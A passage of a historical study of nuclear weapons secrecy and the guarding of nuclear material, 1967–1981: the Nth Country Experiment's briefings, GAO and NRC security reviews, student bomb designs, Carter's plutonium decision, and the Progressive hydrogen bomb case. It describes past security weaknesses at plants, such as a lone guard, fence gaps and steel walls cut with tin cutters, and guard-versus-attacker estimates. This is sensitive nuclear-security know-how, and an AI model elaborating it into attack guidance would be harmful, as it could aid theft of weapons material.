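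The physicists and the reviewers differ more sharply over how far to trust an untested design. The physicists considered theirs credible, but the reviewers thought that at least its predicted yield deserved less trust. American designers had gained their confidence from nuclear tests. Dennis cites research that between 10 and 30 percent of those tests served to check the predictions of computer programs, and that designers were often happy to be within 25 percent. An Nth country's designers would have had no such test record and no Livermore committee to tell them whether they were right. Their government could have tested the bomb, which might have revealed the programme, or kept it untested and hoped that its neighbours believed it would work.

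After the experiment, Selden joined Livermore's design group, and almost half a year later he wrote an epilogue to the 1969 report about how the work looked from there. He had designed a bomb from library books and then learned the trade from its practitioners, so he was better placed than anyone to say what the books had lacked, but censors blacked out nearly all of the epilogue.

### Briefings, black ink and releases

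From 1967 to the summer of 1968, Dobson and Selden presented their findings across the government. After trial runs at Livermore and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the military, they briefed the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, among others. They finished at the weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos. They modelled the talk on the *Huntley-Brinkley Report*, a television news programme, and spoke as representatives of their imaginary country's atomic energy commission.

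The message reached people who could have acted on it. The written version went to the chairman of the commission and the head of the arms control agency, and Congress's copy carried a slip for members to initial. But no decision citing the experiment has come to light in the histories or document collections, though many of the relevant State Department and commission files may never have been searched for one.

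Its private circulation may explain part of this. Only people with clearances could attend the briefing, so no newspaper demanded a response and no official had to explain why nothing had changed. Many in the audience already took the Nth country problem seriously, and the briefing gave them a good example of it. The result was an argument for relaxing secrecy about design, since secrecy had not stopped three young physicists, but the commission made their whole report secret. This was an early version of tiered access, the practice of publishing a finding's conclusions while giving the details only to vetted people, because anyone could know that the experiment had taken place and succeeded.

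The public learned the details slowly. In 1995 the Energy Department, which had inherited the commission's weapons work, released a heavily redacted version of the summary report after a request from the National Security Archive. Newspapers took notice only in 2003, when journalists interviewed Dobson and Selden and the Archive publicised the document. In January 2025 the Archive published the 1969 report on the briefings, which was even more heavily redacted, and appealed against the redactions.

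The reviewers withheld the whole bibliography, although every item in it was a public document. Wellerstein finds the secrecy "rather silly", given that the experiment's purpose was to show how little secrecy could prevent. He also objects that historians cannot tell whether the physicists followed the same route as Los Alamos or found another. The Archive's researchers were frustrated by some of the cuts but found it hard to fault the government for protecting design information. The reviewers have the better case on the bibliography. Three able people spent many months finding out which publications mattered, and publishing their selection would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. That does not justify every cut, and the Archive suspects that the department withheld passages in 2025 that it had already released in the earlier report.

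### The treaty that controlled materials

While the physicists were giving their talks, diplomats were finishing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them, and states that had them promised not to help others do so. Handing over a design would break that promise, but the treaty's inspections cover material. Each member without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that places all the fissionable material in its peaceful nuclear work under the agency's safeguards. *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, from the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, reprints Australia's agreement beside the treaty. Exporters may supply such material, and equipment made specially to produce it, only where safeguards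 apply. The treaty commits its members to exchange information for peaceful purposes as fully as possible, and it does not restrict scientific publication.

The experiment supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty's approach of inspecting nuclear material, since it suggested that designs were within reach and material was the expensive part. But it could have had little influence on the treaty. The United Nations had called for such an agreement in 1961, and the United States submitted a draft in 1965, before the physicists had a complete design. When the State Department and the arms control agency heard the briefing in December 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet agreed on the article about inspection, which they completed the following month. By then, however, the negotiators had long since chosen to inspect material and were arguing about who would inspect the nuclear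 plants of western Europe. Many governments wanted nuclear power and the science behind it, so a treaty that restricted knowledge would have attracted few members.

Dobson described the choice in similar terms. Amusing Planet's *The 1967 Experiment That Proved Anyone Can Design a Nuclear Weapon* (2023) quotes him recalling that in the 1950s some people trusted in keeping the ideas secret and others in locking up the material. By the time he spoke, he had little hope for locking up the material and none for secrecy.

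The later record is at least compatible with the treaty's approach. Nautilus counts nine nuclear powers in 2026, far fewer than Kennedy feared, although alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also kept many capable countries from trying. The approach had a weakness that American planners had identified in 1946. They rejected the idea of leaving nuclear plants in national hands under international inspection because inspectors can detect that a government has diverted material but cannot prevent it from doing so. The treaty also left each government to guard its own stocks as it saw fit.

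## Student bomb designs and the guarding of nuclear material, 1973–1980

By the early 1970s, private companies in the United States held plutonium and highly enriched uranium for reactors and research, and the government had long trusted them to guard the material. Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed atomic and hydrogen bombs at Los Alamos, thought the companies were guarding it badly. He argued that a few capable people could design a crude bomb from published sources. If he was right, a terrorist's main obstacle was getting the material, and a determined group could probably steal it.

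Two students soon seemed to prove his point about design, and one of them, John Aristotle Phillips, became famous as the "A-Bomb Kid". The government tightened its rules for guarding nuclear material in these years, but it had started doing so before either student began work.

### Theodore Taylor's warning

Theodore Taylor had held a security clearance and advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on safeguards, so he was not an outsider and officials already knew his views. The writer John McPhee made Taylor's case public in *The Curve of Binding Energy*, which appeared in *The New Yorker* in late 1973 and as a book in 1974. That year Taylor and Mason Willrich, a law professor, also published *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards*, part of an energy study funded by the Ford Foundation.

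Theodore Taylor's past as a weapons designer gave his warning weight but limited what he could say. A detailed explanation of why a bomb was easy to design might have disclosed Restricted Data, so readers had to take his word. The Nth Country Experiment had tested the claim, but the government still kept the report secret. A student who had never seen a classified document could offer the public stronger evidence.

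### What the auditors found

Taylor's other claim, that the plants were easy to rob, did not depend on secrets, and Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) had already begun to check it. The GAO sent auditors to three plants in 1972 and published the results in November 1973.

Before 1966, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*, the AEC set no specific rules for how its licensees, the companies and universities allowed to hold the material, should protect it. Plutonium was worth about $4,550 a pound, and the AEC assumed that owners would guard it carefully because of its value. But a company's financial loss from a theft would be far smaller than the harm the stolen plutonium might do to a city. After one licensee could not account for a substantial quantity of material in 1966, the AEC decided to write rules, the first of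 which took effect in July 1970.

The auditors judged two of the three plants inadequately protected. At one, a single guard was on duty at any time, and a building hid about 80 percent of the main plant area from his post. The auditors found 13 weaknesses in the fence. They used ordinary tin cutters to make a 19-inch cut in a sample of a storage building's steel wall within 30 seconds.

AEC inspectors had visited the same plant in June 1972 and rated its barriers and storage "good". A second AEC team went in July, after the auditors had reported their findings, and described a weak fence, damaged locks and a badly supervised guard force, but found only two violations. The rules required plants to have such things as a locked building and a patrol at least every four hours, but did not specify what kind of thief these measures should stop.

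The AEC had since adopted the aim that nobody should be able to steal the most sensitive material without "a significant armed attack". GAO wanted a more specific definition, so that companies would know what to prepare for and inspectors would know what to check. An industry organisation also objected to the vagueness, complaining of heavy spending against "an unnamed and ill-defined threat".

### Fifteen attackers and two guards

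In April 1974 David Rosenbaum and several colleagues gave the AEC their *Special Safeguards Study*, usually called the Rosenbaum report. The group put the largest credible threat at 15 highly trained attackers, three of whom might be employees of the company they were robbing. The AEC had just strengthened its rules, but the group considered them still inadequate.

Congress responded with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which split the AEC in two. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating private nuclear companies, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research and weapons. The Act also told the NRC to study whether it needed its own security force.

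The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected a federal guard force for the nuclear industry. Its *Security Agency Study* (1976) concluded that properly trained private guards could do as well as federal ones. The study expected the industry to have some 150 reactors and ten fuel plants within about ten years, and estimated that a federal force to protect them might need 6,000 guards. The whole NRC then had about 2,250 staff. The study compared private and federal guards but did not judge whether the existing protection was adequate.

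However, federal guards were already replacing private ones on the roads. Edlow and Rudolph (1976), who worked for a nuclear shipping company, wrote in *Physical Security During Transportation-1976* that the government was "quietly taking over" the transport of the most sensitive material. ERDA was starting to move its own material between plants, and the remaining commercial traffic was too small to support a separate private service.

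Two critics of the industry, Arthur Tamplin and Thomas Cochran, used Rosenbaum's number to attack the new rules. Tamplin, a biophysicist who had worked at an AEC laboratory, and Cochran, a nuclear physicist, were on the staff of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. In their *NRDC Statement Before the Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment* (1976), they told Congress that the rules required only two guards with pistols, who might face six to 15 attackers with automatic weapons, and that one or both guards might be part of the plot.

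The NRC's staff disagreed with Tamplin and Cochran about both the guards and the attackers. They said the two guards would also have shotguns, could defeat two attackers and could hold off as many as ten until help arrived. They expected thieves to carry only small arms. Cochran replied that Patty Hearst, the kidnapped newspaper heiress who had joined her captors in a bank robbery, was much better armed than that.

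Rosenbaum's number was a planning assumption, since nobody had uncovered a plot on that scale. The NRC looked for a firmer figure in 19 studies and in interviews with the FBI, the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and local police. A draft summary that Tamplin and Cochran obtained put the consensus threat at six to eight outside attackers, very probably no more than 12, and two or three insiders working together. That was about half Rosenbaum's estimate but still several times the number of guards.

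### Two student designs

*The Plutonium Connection* (1975), an episode of the American television series NOVA, examined a question from Taylor's work about how likely terrorists were to steal plutonium meant for reactors and use it for blackmail. Its makers had a student design a bomb from unclassified sources. They kept the student's name and the details of the design out of the programme.

Phillips produced his design in 1976 for a seminar on arms control at Princeton, where he was an undergraduate in need of better marks. His teachers were Harold Feiveson, a specialist in nuclear policy, and Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had once worked with Taylor on a spaceship propelled by nuclear explosions. Lange recounts in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, that Phillips gathered what he could from public sources, filled one gap with a guess and received an A.

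Phillips's mark came from a very able physicist, but it is weaker evidence that his design would work than Livermore's calculations were for the Nth Country design. Lange remembers that people on campus argued for months about whether the bomb would work. Phillips showed more clearly how much of the information for a design an undergraduate could collect in a short time.

Dyson and Phillips took the story to the press together, reasoning that if no secrets were left, people had to know that before it could make any difference. But Phillips did not release the paper, and he refused French and Pakistani callers who asked for a copy.

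The story has since grown. Time wrote that the government had to classify the paper and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips, and IFLScience ran the headline *The FBI Once Confiscated a Student's Paper for Designing a Nuclear Bomb*. Lange mentions no seizure, classification or kidnapping, and says only that the Pakistanis telephoned. He was writing a light-hearted column more than thirty years later and could have left things out, though it seems unlikely that he would omit an FBI seizure. The popular version is unproven until a classification order or an FBI receipt turns up.

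Even if no one seized the paper, it might have been "born classified", meaning secret from the moment Phillips wrote it, without any government action. Time reported that his public sources became a top-secret document once he had put them together, which sounds like a loose description of that doctrine.

### The site reviews and the 1979 rule

In January 1976, the NRC began checking whether its licensees could stop theft by either one dishonest employee, in any job, or three well-trained outsiders with legally obtainable weapons, possibly helped by one insider. ERDA joined the reviews in March.

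Carl Builder, the NRC's head of safeguards, wrote in an internal memorandum that he could not say whether the existing protection was adequate. He feared that some or even many plants could not stop a threat as small as the one his inspectors assumed. Tamplin and Cochran got hold of the memorandum and petitioned the NRC for emergency action, asking that the US Marshals Service guard the plants and that all shipments stop except those essential for defence.

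NRC and ERDA's *Joint ERDA-NRC Task Force on Safeguards* (1977), which Builder directed, assessed whether 15 plants could stop three outsiders and whether they could stop a dishonest employee. Eight could stop both threats, one could stop only the outsiders, four could stop only the employee, and two could stop neither. The plants mostly complied with the rules, but the rules still did not specify how strong a thief the plants had to stop, a gap GAO had pointed out in 1973.

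The task force knew of no person or group planning a theft and no black market in nuclear material. It recommended stronger protection anyway, as a matter of prudence, against conspiracies among employees and "determined violent assaults". It also set a rough limit on the protection that could reasonably be expected. It thought almost any institution in the country might be vulnerable to many more than about six attackers, or to weapons much heavier than automatic rifles.

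Most licensees worried about the expense. Several said that fighting off an assault was the government's job, and some considered giving up the material. The task force estimated that the improvements would take two to four years.

The government had been slow to pay for such improvements itself. According to a later GAO report, the agency responsible for the weapons contractors' plants asked for $27 million in fiscal year 1975 to improve their security, and the White House budget office approved none of it.

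The NRC soon adopted a more demanding standard. By 1977, it had required the plants to begin preparing for two or more insiders working with several outsiders armed with automatic rifles, recoilless rifles and high explosives, according to *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter in a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The NRC also required background investigations of employees who might be able to arrange a theft.

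The Safeguards Upgrade Rule of 1979 added the stronger requirements to the regulations, including armed guards on site, hardened vaults and alarm stations, weapons searches at the entrance, a second search at the exit, and plans for responding to an attack. *Physical Protection Requirements for Nonpower Reactor Licensees Possessing Formula Quantities of SSNM* (Dircks, 1982), by the NRC's senior staff official, lists many of these as measures that research reactors could do without.

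On 24 July 1979 the commission let operators of those reactors delay compliance while its staff wrote separate requirements for them. Fifteen operators held enough highly enriched uranium to be affected, and ten were universities, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The staff argued that a thief would have to take many fuel elements and then reprocess them to recover the uranium. In November 1982 the staff were still proposing the separate requirements, and expected no more than three of the 15 operators to need the full set. The delay gave universities more time to strengthen the guarding of their uranium, even though nobody could stop a capable student there from reading about bomb design.

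### Why the rules changed

Nearly every explanation of the tighter rules is partly true, but some involve events that came too late to have caused the first changes.

The AEC proposed stronger rules for its licensees in February 1973, before *The Curve of Binding Energy* appeared and about two years before NOVA's programme. An internal AEC study had recommended many of the changes in September 1971, but the agency was slow to act. GAO's auditors gave the AEC their findings in June 1972, which may well have hurried it along, although their public report came later.

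Tamplin and Cochran say that two GAO audits, *Nuclear Theft* and the Rosenbaum report "prodded" the AEC into changing its rules in 1974. The Rosenbaum report cannot have done so, because it criticized rules the AEC had just issued. Its influence on Congress is better documented. The NRC's draft summary says the report heightened congressional concern, and the NRC later attributed the study Congress ordered to several earlier reports and the hearings that followed them.

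Taylor's influence is harder to measure because he could have shaped policy both privately and publicly. His arguments reached the public too late to have inspired the 1973 proposals, but officials had already been hearing them in private. After the book came out, members of Congress and journalists knew the argument too, which made it harder for the AEC not to act on its plans.

The student bomb designs drew public attention after the government had begun to tighten the guarding of nuclear material. By the time of NOVA's programme, the 1974 rules were in force and Congress had ordered its study. The site reviews began in January 1976, and the task force recommended the stronger standard that July. Lange dates the public excitement over Phillips to 1977, when the NRC was already strengthening the guard, and jokes that it brought reinforced guards to every breeder reactor on the planet. Phillips's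 fame could have helped keep up public support for the 1979 rule, but there is no sign of this in the official explanations.

India's test of a nuclear explosive on 18 May 1974 added to the pressure. *Nuclear Proliferation*, a memoir by the science adviser to Senator John Glenn, says governments focused on the dangers of plutonium only after that explosion. Glenn led Senate hearings on the subject from January 1976, where David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, called for a complete stop to exports of nuclear devices and material. The test was mainly an argument for controlling exports, however, because India's government had made its own plutonium in a programme it had described as peaceful. More guards at an American fuel plant would not have prevented that.

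Terrorism was one argument for guarding nuclear material. *The Non-State Adversary* reports that about 1,000 people had died in international terrorist incidents since 1968. It attributes the growing concern about nuclear theft to that violence, the expansion of nuclear power, the environmental movement and the public's falling trust in officials, and does not list student bomb designs as a cause.

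The threat to nuclear plants was much less dramatic. The same chapter reports 288 threats or violent incidents at American nuclear sites and offices from 1969 to 1975, of which 240 were bomb threats, with no known deaths. The incident closest to what Taylor feared was a possible theft of a tiny amount of plutonium. In 1978, however, an NRC inquiry concluded that public information about possible thefts remained unclear, partly because attention had focused on one case, the loss at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania.

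The rules would probably have changed in much the same way, and perhaps at much the same time, without the students. But the AEC might well have taken longer to act on its 1971 recommendations if it had not been for the auditors and Rosenbaum.

### The argument against plutonium fuel

Guards protected existing nuclear material, but Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, and his colleague Feiveson, who had taught Phillips's seminar, wanted the country to make less new material.

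Reactors make plutonium, which can be used as fuel once a reprocessing plant has extracted it. A breeder reactor can produce more plutonium than it consumes. The AEC had planned to base the world's future energy supply on breeders, and the oil embargo of 1973–74 had made the plan more attractive. Tamplin and Cochran expected the plan to put thousands of tons of plutonium in private hands and hundreds of tons on the world's transport networks. Separated plutonium does not give off the intense radiation that used fuel does, so a thief could carry it away much more easily.

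Von Hippel learned of the AEC's plan from Feiveson, and the two organised a group with a colleague, Robert Williams, to criticise it. In an article of December 1976, the three and Taylor argued that the country could wait before using plutonium as fuel. They assumed that someone with plutonium might be able to make a bomb, so they did not need a bomb design to make their case, and they asked whether reactors needed plutonium at all.

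Supporters of plutonium fuel replied that guards and accounting could keep the risk acceptably low. Tamplin and Cochran answered that these supporters never said how large a risk they would accept, and invited Congress to ask them how many successful thefts and nuclear explosions per decade they would tolerate. That was a debating point, but a fair one, because the industry's case depended on an estimate that nobody had. Opponents had no estimate either, but they could argue that the economic benefit was too small to justify even a small risk.

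On 7 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would put off commercial reprocessing and the use of plutonium as fuel. Von Hippel and Kurokawa, in *Citizen Scientist*, say that the Princeton group's work helped provide the analytical basis for the decision. Von Hippel is describing his own influence, but the claim is modest and plausible, since an administration that wanted to give up a large energy programme would have needed such an analysis. Congress agreed to stop the breeder programme about five years later.

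Carter had other reasons, and he was not the first president to act. He had made nuclear proliferation a campaign issue in a speech at the United Nations in May 1976. Martinez (2002) notes in *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* that President Gerald Ford ordered a temporary ban on reprocessing on 28 October 1976, days before he lost the election. India's 1974 nuclear test had shown both men that a country could make a nuclear explosive with plutonium from a programme it called peaceful.

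The two Princeton efforts are a useful comparison, though only a single case. Phillips's paper won far more attention, but many officials already believed what it showed. Officials were unsure whether they could abandon plutonium fuel without running short of electricity, and the work of Feiveson, von Hippel and Williams, which included a proposal, gave them reason to think they could.

### What the tighter guarding cost

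Tamplin and Cochran, who were among the loudest critics of weak security, wanted existing nuclear material better protected immediately. But they doubted that any system could protect a large plutonium industry without damaging civil liberties. They objected to security clearances for nuclear workers, which intrude on the lives of the workers' families and friends, and to a proposal for yearly psychological tests. They cited a report that the Texas state police were collecting dossiers on opponents of nuclear power, supposedly to identify terrorists. They expected a theft of plutonium to lead to searches without warrants and perhaps martial law.

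The critics saw this as a reason to give up plutonium fuel, while the NRC saw it as a reason to write the rules carefully. The NRC found that federal and private guards would have much the same effect on civil liberties, which depended more on what guards did than on who employed them. This answered Congress's question but not the larger one of whether the country should have an industry that needed so many guards. The background investigations that critics predicted were introduced, but their worst predictions concerned an industry that the United States did not build, so nobody can say whether those were right.

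Publicity was another drawback, because people who warned about nuclear theft were also advertising it. Taylor's books and NOVA's programme created what Bostrom calls idea and attention hazards. Anyone, including people with bad intentions, could learn from them that the material was worth stealing and might not be hard to steal.

The publicity may also have helped hoaxers who had no nuclear material, because a bomb threat is more believable once the public has heard that a college student can design a bomb. *The Non-State Adversary* counts 38 nuclear hoaxes in roughly the same years as the 288 incidents, and points out that extortion by a credible threat takes much less skill than building a bomb. Most of these hoaxes came before the students were famous, however, so the students did not cause those.

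Those who described the weaknesses took some steps to limit the harm. The students withheld their designs. GAO told the AEC about the weak fence more than a year before telling the public, and it did not name the plants because they held classified material. The AEC said the company had repaired the fence by the time GAO's report appeared.

In February 1976 the NRC's staff met Tamplin and Cochran in public, then asked them not to release the transcript because it showed how the staff decided whether a plant was safe. The commissioners overruled the staff and published it. The transcript included the staff's assurance that two guards could hold off ten attackers, a detail that would have been of some use to a thief but was probably of more interest to Congress.

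## The Progressive case and the limits of secrecy law, 1978–1981

The students of the 1970s pieced their bomb designs together from scattered public sources. In May 1979 Dimitri Rotow, a student doing research for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found a secret progress report on nuclear weapons on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The timing was awkward for the government, which had recently persuaded a federal judge to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that can be hundreds of times as powerful as those dropped on Japan. The government's lawyers had argued that nobody could find the article's central ideas in public sources.

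### The open shelves

Officials had released the paper by mistake. According to GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), anyone could have read it between July 1975 and May 1979, on request or in the library's public section, and nobody recorded who had read or copied it. The mistake occurred during a programme that declassified nearly 1.5 million documents from 1971 to 1976. To finish quickly, officials took shortcuts and used some reviewers who lacked expertise in classification or did not understand the subject.

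GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reported that officials had wrongly released about 6 percent of the documents in one group they rechecked. At that rate, there would be some 90,000 errors across the whole programme, but the group may not have been typical, since officials had good reason to start with papers on weapons. An expert involved in the review testified that the release of one paper was the most serious security breach since the Second World War. That is hard to test, because nobody knows whether a foreign agent ever read the paper. The auditors also thought that the Energy Department, which had taken over ERDA's work, had not tried very hard to recover it quickly.

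The discovery promptly led the department to restrict access to doubtful documents and begin rechecking them. It also led to a Senate subcommittee hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Erroneous declassification of nuclear weapons information* (1980). Rotow did not have to argue for a policy change, since no official defended leaving such papers on a public shelf. But because he had found the government's own account, he showed only that officials had lost control of their documents. The question behind the magazine's article was whether an outsider could produce such an account without those documents.

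### Morland's article

Howard Morland, who wrote the article, was a freelance writer and former air force pilot who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* recounts that Morland had read a history of the hydrogen bomb by Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore laboratory. York attacked the secrecy around the weapon but declined to reveal the one central technical fact that he said was still secret, and Morland decided to find it. He believed that secrecy made citizens avoid the subject and leave decisions to experts.

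In 1978 the magazine's editors, Erwin Knoll and Sam Day, asked Morland for an article on government secrecy. He read public sources, visited weapons plants and museums, and interviewed officials and scientists. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) says this took six months. Wellerstein says it took two years, but he may be counting earlier reading. He writes that the government suspected a classified source, but a congressional inquiry later noted that the government's lawyers did not argue in court that Morland had seen secret documents.

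DeVolpi, Marsh and their two co-authors were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and none had worked on nuclear weapons. Day sent them a draft of the article in February 1979. They found serious technical errors and no quantities. Some of the ideas were new to them, but they thought any competent physicist would probably reach the same ideas. A country starting from the article would still need a development effort costing billions of dollars. The physicists were not neutral, since they later gave evidence against the government's case, but they had formed these opinions before it began.

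George Stanford, one of the four, warned Day that publication might strip the hydrogen bomb of its mystique and prompt some country to begin research it would otherwise not have begun. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had obtained a copy from another reader, telephoned the magazine with similar arguments. When the editors rejected them, he gave his copy to the Energy Department.

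### From the review to the withdrawal

On 27 February the department received a copy of the article from the magazine itself, with a letter from Day asking officials to check its technical accuracy. Officials had replied to the Pennsylvania physicists' manuscript despite Norris Bradbury's advice to stay silent, and they replied again this time. On 1 March the department's general counsel told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data, and the next day another official offered to help rewrite those portions. The magazine refused on 7 March, and the government sued the next day.

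Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March. On 26 March he proposed that a panel of two weapons scientists, two representatives of the press and a lawyer or retired judge settle the disputed passages within ten days. The proposal failed, and he granted a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial.

The press was unsure at first. On 11 March *The New York Times* thought a week or two of restraint was acceptable, but two weeks later it argued that the government had not proved its case. Others tried to show how much was already public. That spring the *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter, Joe Manning, to public libraries for a week, and he wrote an article on hydrogen bombs without any contact with *The Progressive*. In a talk recorded by MPR (1979), Knoll said the court's order forbade him even to tell his audience whether Manning's article was accurate.

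Rotow's discovery gave the defence its best evidence, and the magazine's lawyers asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused. The Supreme Court declined on 2 July to order a faster appeal because the magazine's lawyers had been slow with their filings.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had meanwhile been running a contest as a hobby. He collected hydrogen bomb designs based on public information and sent them to the Energy Department for clearance. The first design the department classified would win, and its classification would in effect confirm that the design was accurate.

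On 27 August Hansen sent a letter containing his own account of the weapon to Senator Charles Percy, with copies to other members of Congress and several newspapers. He had not seen Morland's article and wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent insiders who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. The department classified the letter, and on 15 September a judge in California ordered a student newspaper in Berkeley not to print it. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper that the order did not cover, published it. On 17 September the government announced that it was dropping both cases, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

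### The government's argument

The government's lawyers first argued that the magazine was about to violate the "reason to believe" clause of the Atomic Energy Act. The Act also lets a court forbid such a disclosure in advance. This mattered because in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, some of the justices had stressed that Congress had passed no law authorising such an order.

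The government's lawyers also argued that information could be Restricted Data from birth even if Morland had produced it himself. They conceded that some of his facts were public but said that collecting public facts could create a secret. Officials had struggled with this doctrine since 1947. The House Committee on Government Operations report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission spent much of the 1960s drafting a regulation for private nuclear research. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer was "not completely satisfied" that the Act covered such work at all. The commission never issued the regulation and went back to signing unfunded contracts in which companies agreed to keep their own discoveries secret.

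The remaining premises were factual. Officials swore that no public source correctly described the type of weapon in the American stockpile, and that publication would help other countries build one sooner. Their most impressive witness was Hans Bethe, who stated that the article's main concepts were not in the public literature and, he believed, were unknown to scientists outside government weapons programmes. A defence witness cited several public sources, including Bethe's own article that the commission had made *Scientific American* cut in 1950.

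### The defence's argument

The magazine's lawyers relied on the rule against prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The lawyers argued that the risk of some unnamed country finishing a bomb somewhat earlier was neither certain nor immediate.

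They also argued that Morland had used sources open to anybody. They cited a 1945 court decision in the case of a man named Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogues and conversations. The court had treated the information as public because anyone willing to make the effort could have gathered it. If the same applied to Morland, other governments could already learn what he had learned, and stopping him would not keep it secret.

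The lawyers also objected to the Act itself. It prohibits communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data but does not mention publishing, and they thought a law allowing censorship should be explicit. They also called the Act too broad, since it covered ideas of any origin, including private ones, and too vague, since a citizen could not reliably know which ideas the government had released.

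### Judge Warren's reasoning

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the judge accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large industry and able scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in its research, and it contained ideas he could not find in public sources. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test.

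Warren answered the point that Morland had used public sources by emphasizing Morland's skill. The British physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren thought this did not make the figure obvious to everyone who had seen the photograph. This is a good reply to the claim that anything deducible is already public, but it is a weaker argument about harm, because a government capable of building a hydrogen bomb would employ physicists with far more training than Morland.

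Warren's decisive argument was the "disparity of risk". A wrong ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which later judges or legislators could repair, whereas a wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be irreversible. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government could suppress reports of troop movements in wartime, and Warren compared the article to such a report.

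Warren compared how bad the two mistakes would be but not how likely each was. By that reasoning, a judge could ban almost any publication with a conceivable link to nuclear war. Warren's own findings suggest that the risk was small, since he wrote that the article "could possibly" help a country that already had an industry and experts. In his favour, he was deciding only whether to hold up an article until a trial, and he could not measure the risk. But he declined the ACLU's suggestion of an independent panel of experts, which he thought would only add to the opinions he had. According to a statement reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, such a panel might well have concluded that many competent scientists could reach the same ideas from public sources.

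No appeal court decided who was right. The judges in Chicago heard argument on 13 September, by which time the government was also claiming that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not protect technical information. The government withdrew four days later, so that claim was never decided either. According to Parker's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (2009), the court then cancelled the injunction, and Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent for decisions about classification. It is a weak precedent because other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's preliminary ruling, and Warren never directly discussed whether private ideas can be secret from birth.

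### The statements that confirmed the article

To win, the government had to persuade the judge that Morland was largely right. It filed many of its statements in secret, but Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, affirmed publicly that the article correctly described the weapon's basic principles in general terms. Jack Rosengren, a weapons expert advising the Energy Department, swore that the article went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design the United States used.

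The Argonne physicists had judged Morland's ideas plausible, but could not tell how closely they matched a real weapon until they read the government's statements. Warren's published findings had much the same effect. He wrote that public sources suggested several possible designs, none of which correctly described the American one, and that Morland's analysis was more accurate. From this, readers could tell which guess to trust.

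The department's rules barred weapons experts from ever confirming or denying a published description, so several physicists regarded the statements as a serious breach of security. Officials replied that they and the Justice Department had decided that Rosengren's statement was unclassified. On 25 April four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator Glenn asking for an investigation. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, by Parker's count. The letter remained classified until 19 March 1980, the day before a House subcommittee held a hearing on the case.

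The government could have avoided much of this by filing every technical statement in secret, though the lawsuit alone would have suggested that Morland was on the right track. Bradbury's policy of silence would have left readers to make up their own minds about an article with serious errors in a magazine with a circulation of about 40,000. The policy survived the episode, and FAS's index of Energy Department documents includes a revision of it from August 2011.

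### What the House committee concluded

The House Committee on Government Operations approved its report on secrecy and private ideas in December 1980, but made no formal findings on Restricted Data or *The Progressive*. Officials had refused to answer many of its questions while the case was open. The two sides settled on 4 September 1980, releasing about 95 percent of the sealed record, but the committee did not receive the papers before its deadline. It published the facts it had gathered and promised its judgement later.

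The committee's discussion nevertheless criticised the government. The evidence cast doubt on the "fitness and fairness" of how officials classified information. The committee asked why the department had abandoned its no-comment policy, whether it had wrongly released the statements by Brown and Rosengren, and whether it timed declassification to suit possible prosecutions. It also observed that the Energy Department might be left with a virtually unenforceable law if the Justice Department did not prosecute anyone. The Justice Department announced with the settlement that it would bring no prosecutions.

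Energy Department witnesses told the committee that the Act did not prohibit possessing Restricted Data or oblige private researchers to submit their work for clearance. A person who thought her own work might contain Restricted Data could therefore keep it, but risked prosecution if she published it. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented newspapers, favoured exempting information that was already widely known, whoever had revealed it.

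The Energy Department wanted no major change to the Act. Its officials considered secrecy from birth vital because of proliferation and terrorism, and counted the case as a success because two judges had issued orders under the Act. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the orders had not suppressed the information. He asked whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself, and the department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, answered that this "may very well be true". The magazine's experience supports this view. The government never won a final judgment, but it delayed the article by six months and left the defendants with legal expenses of about $250,000.

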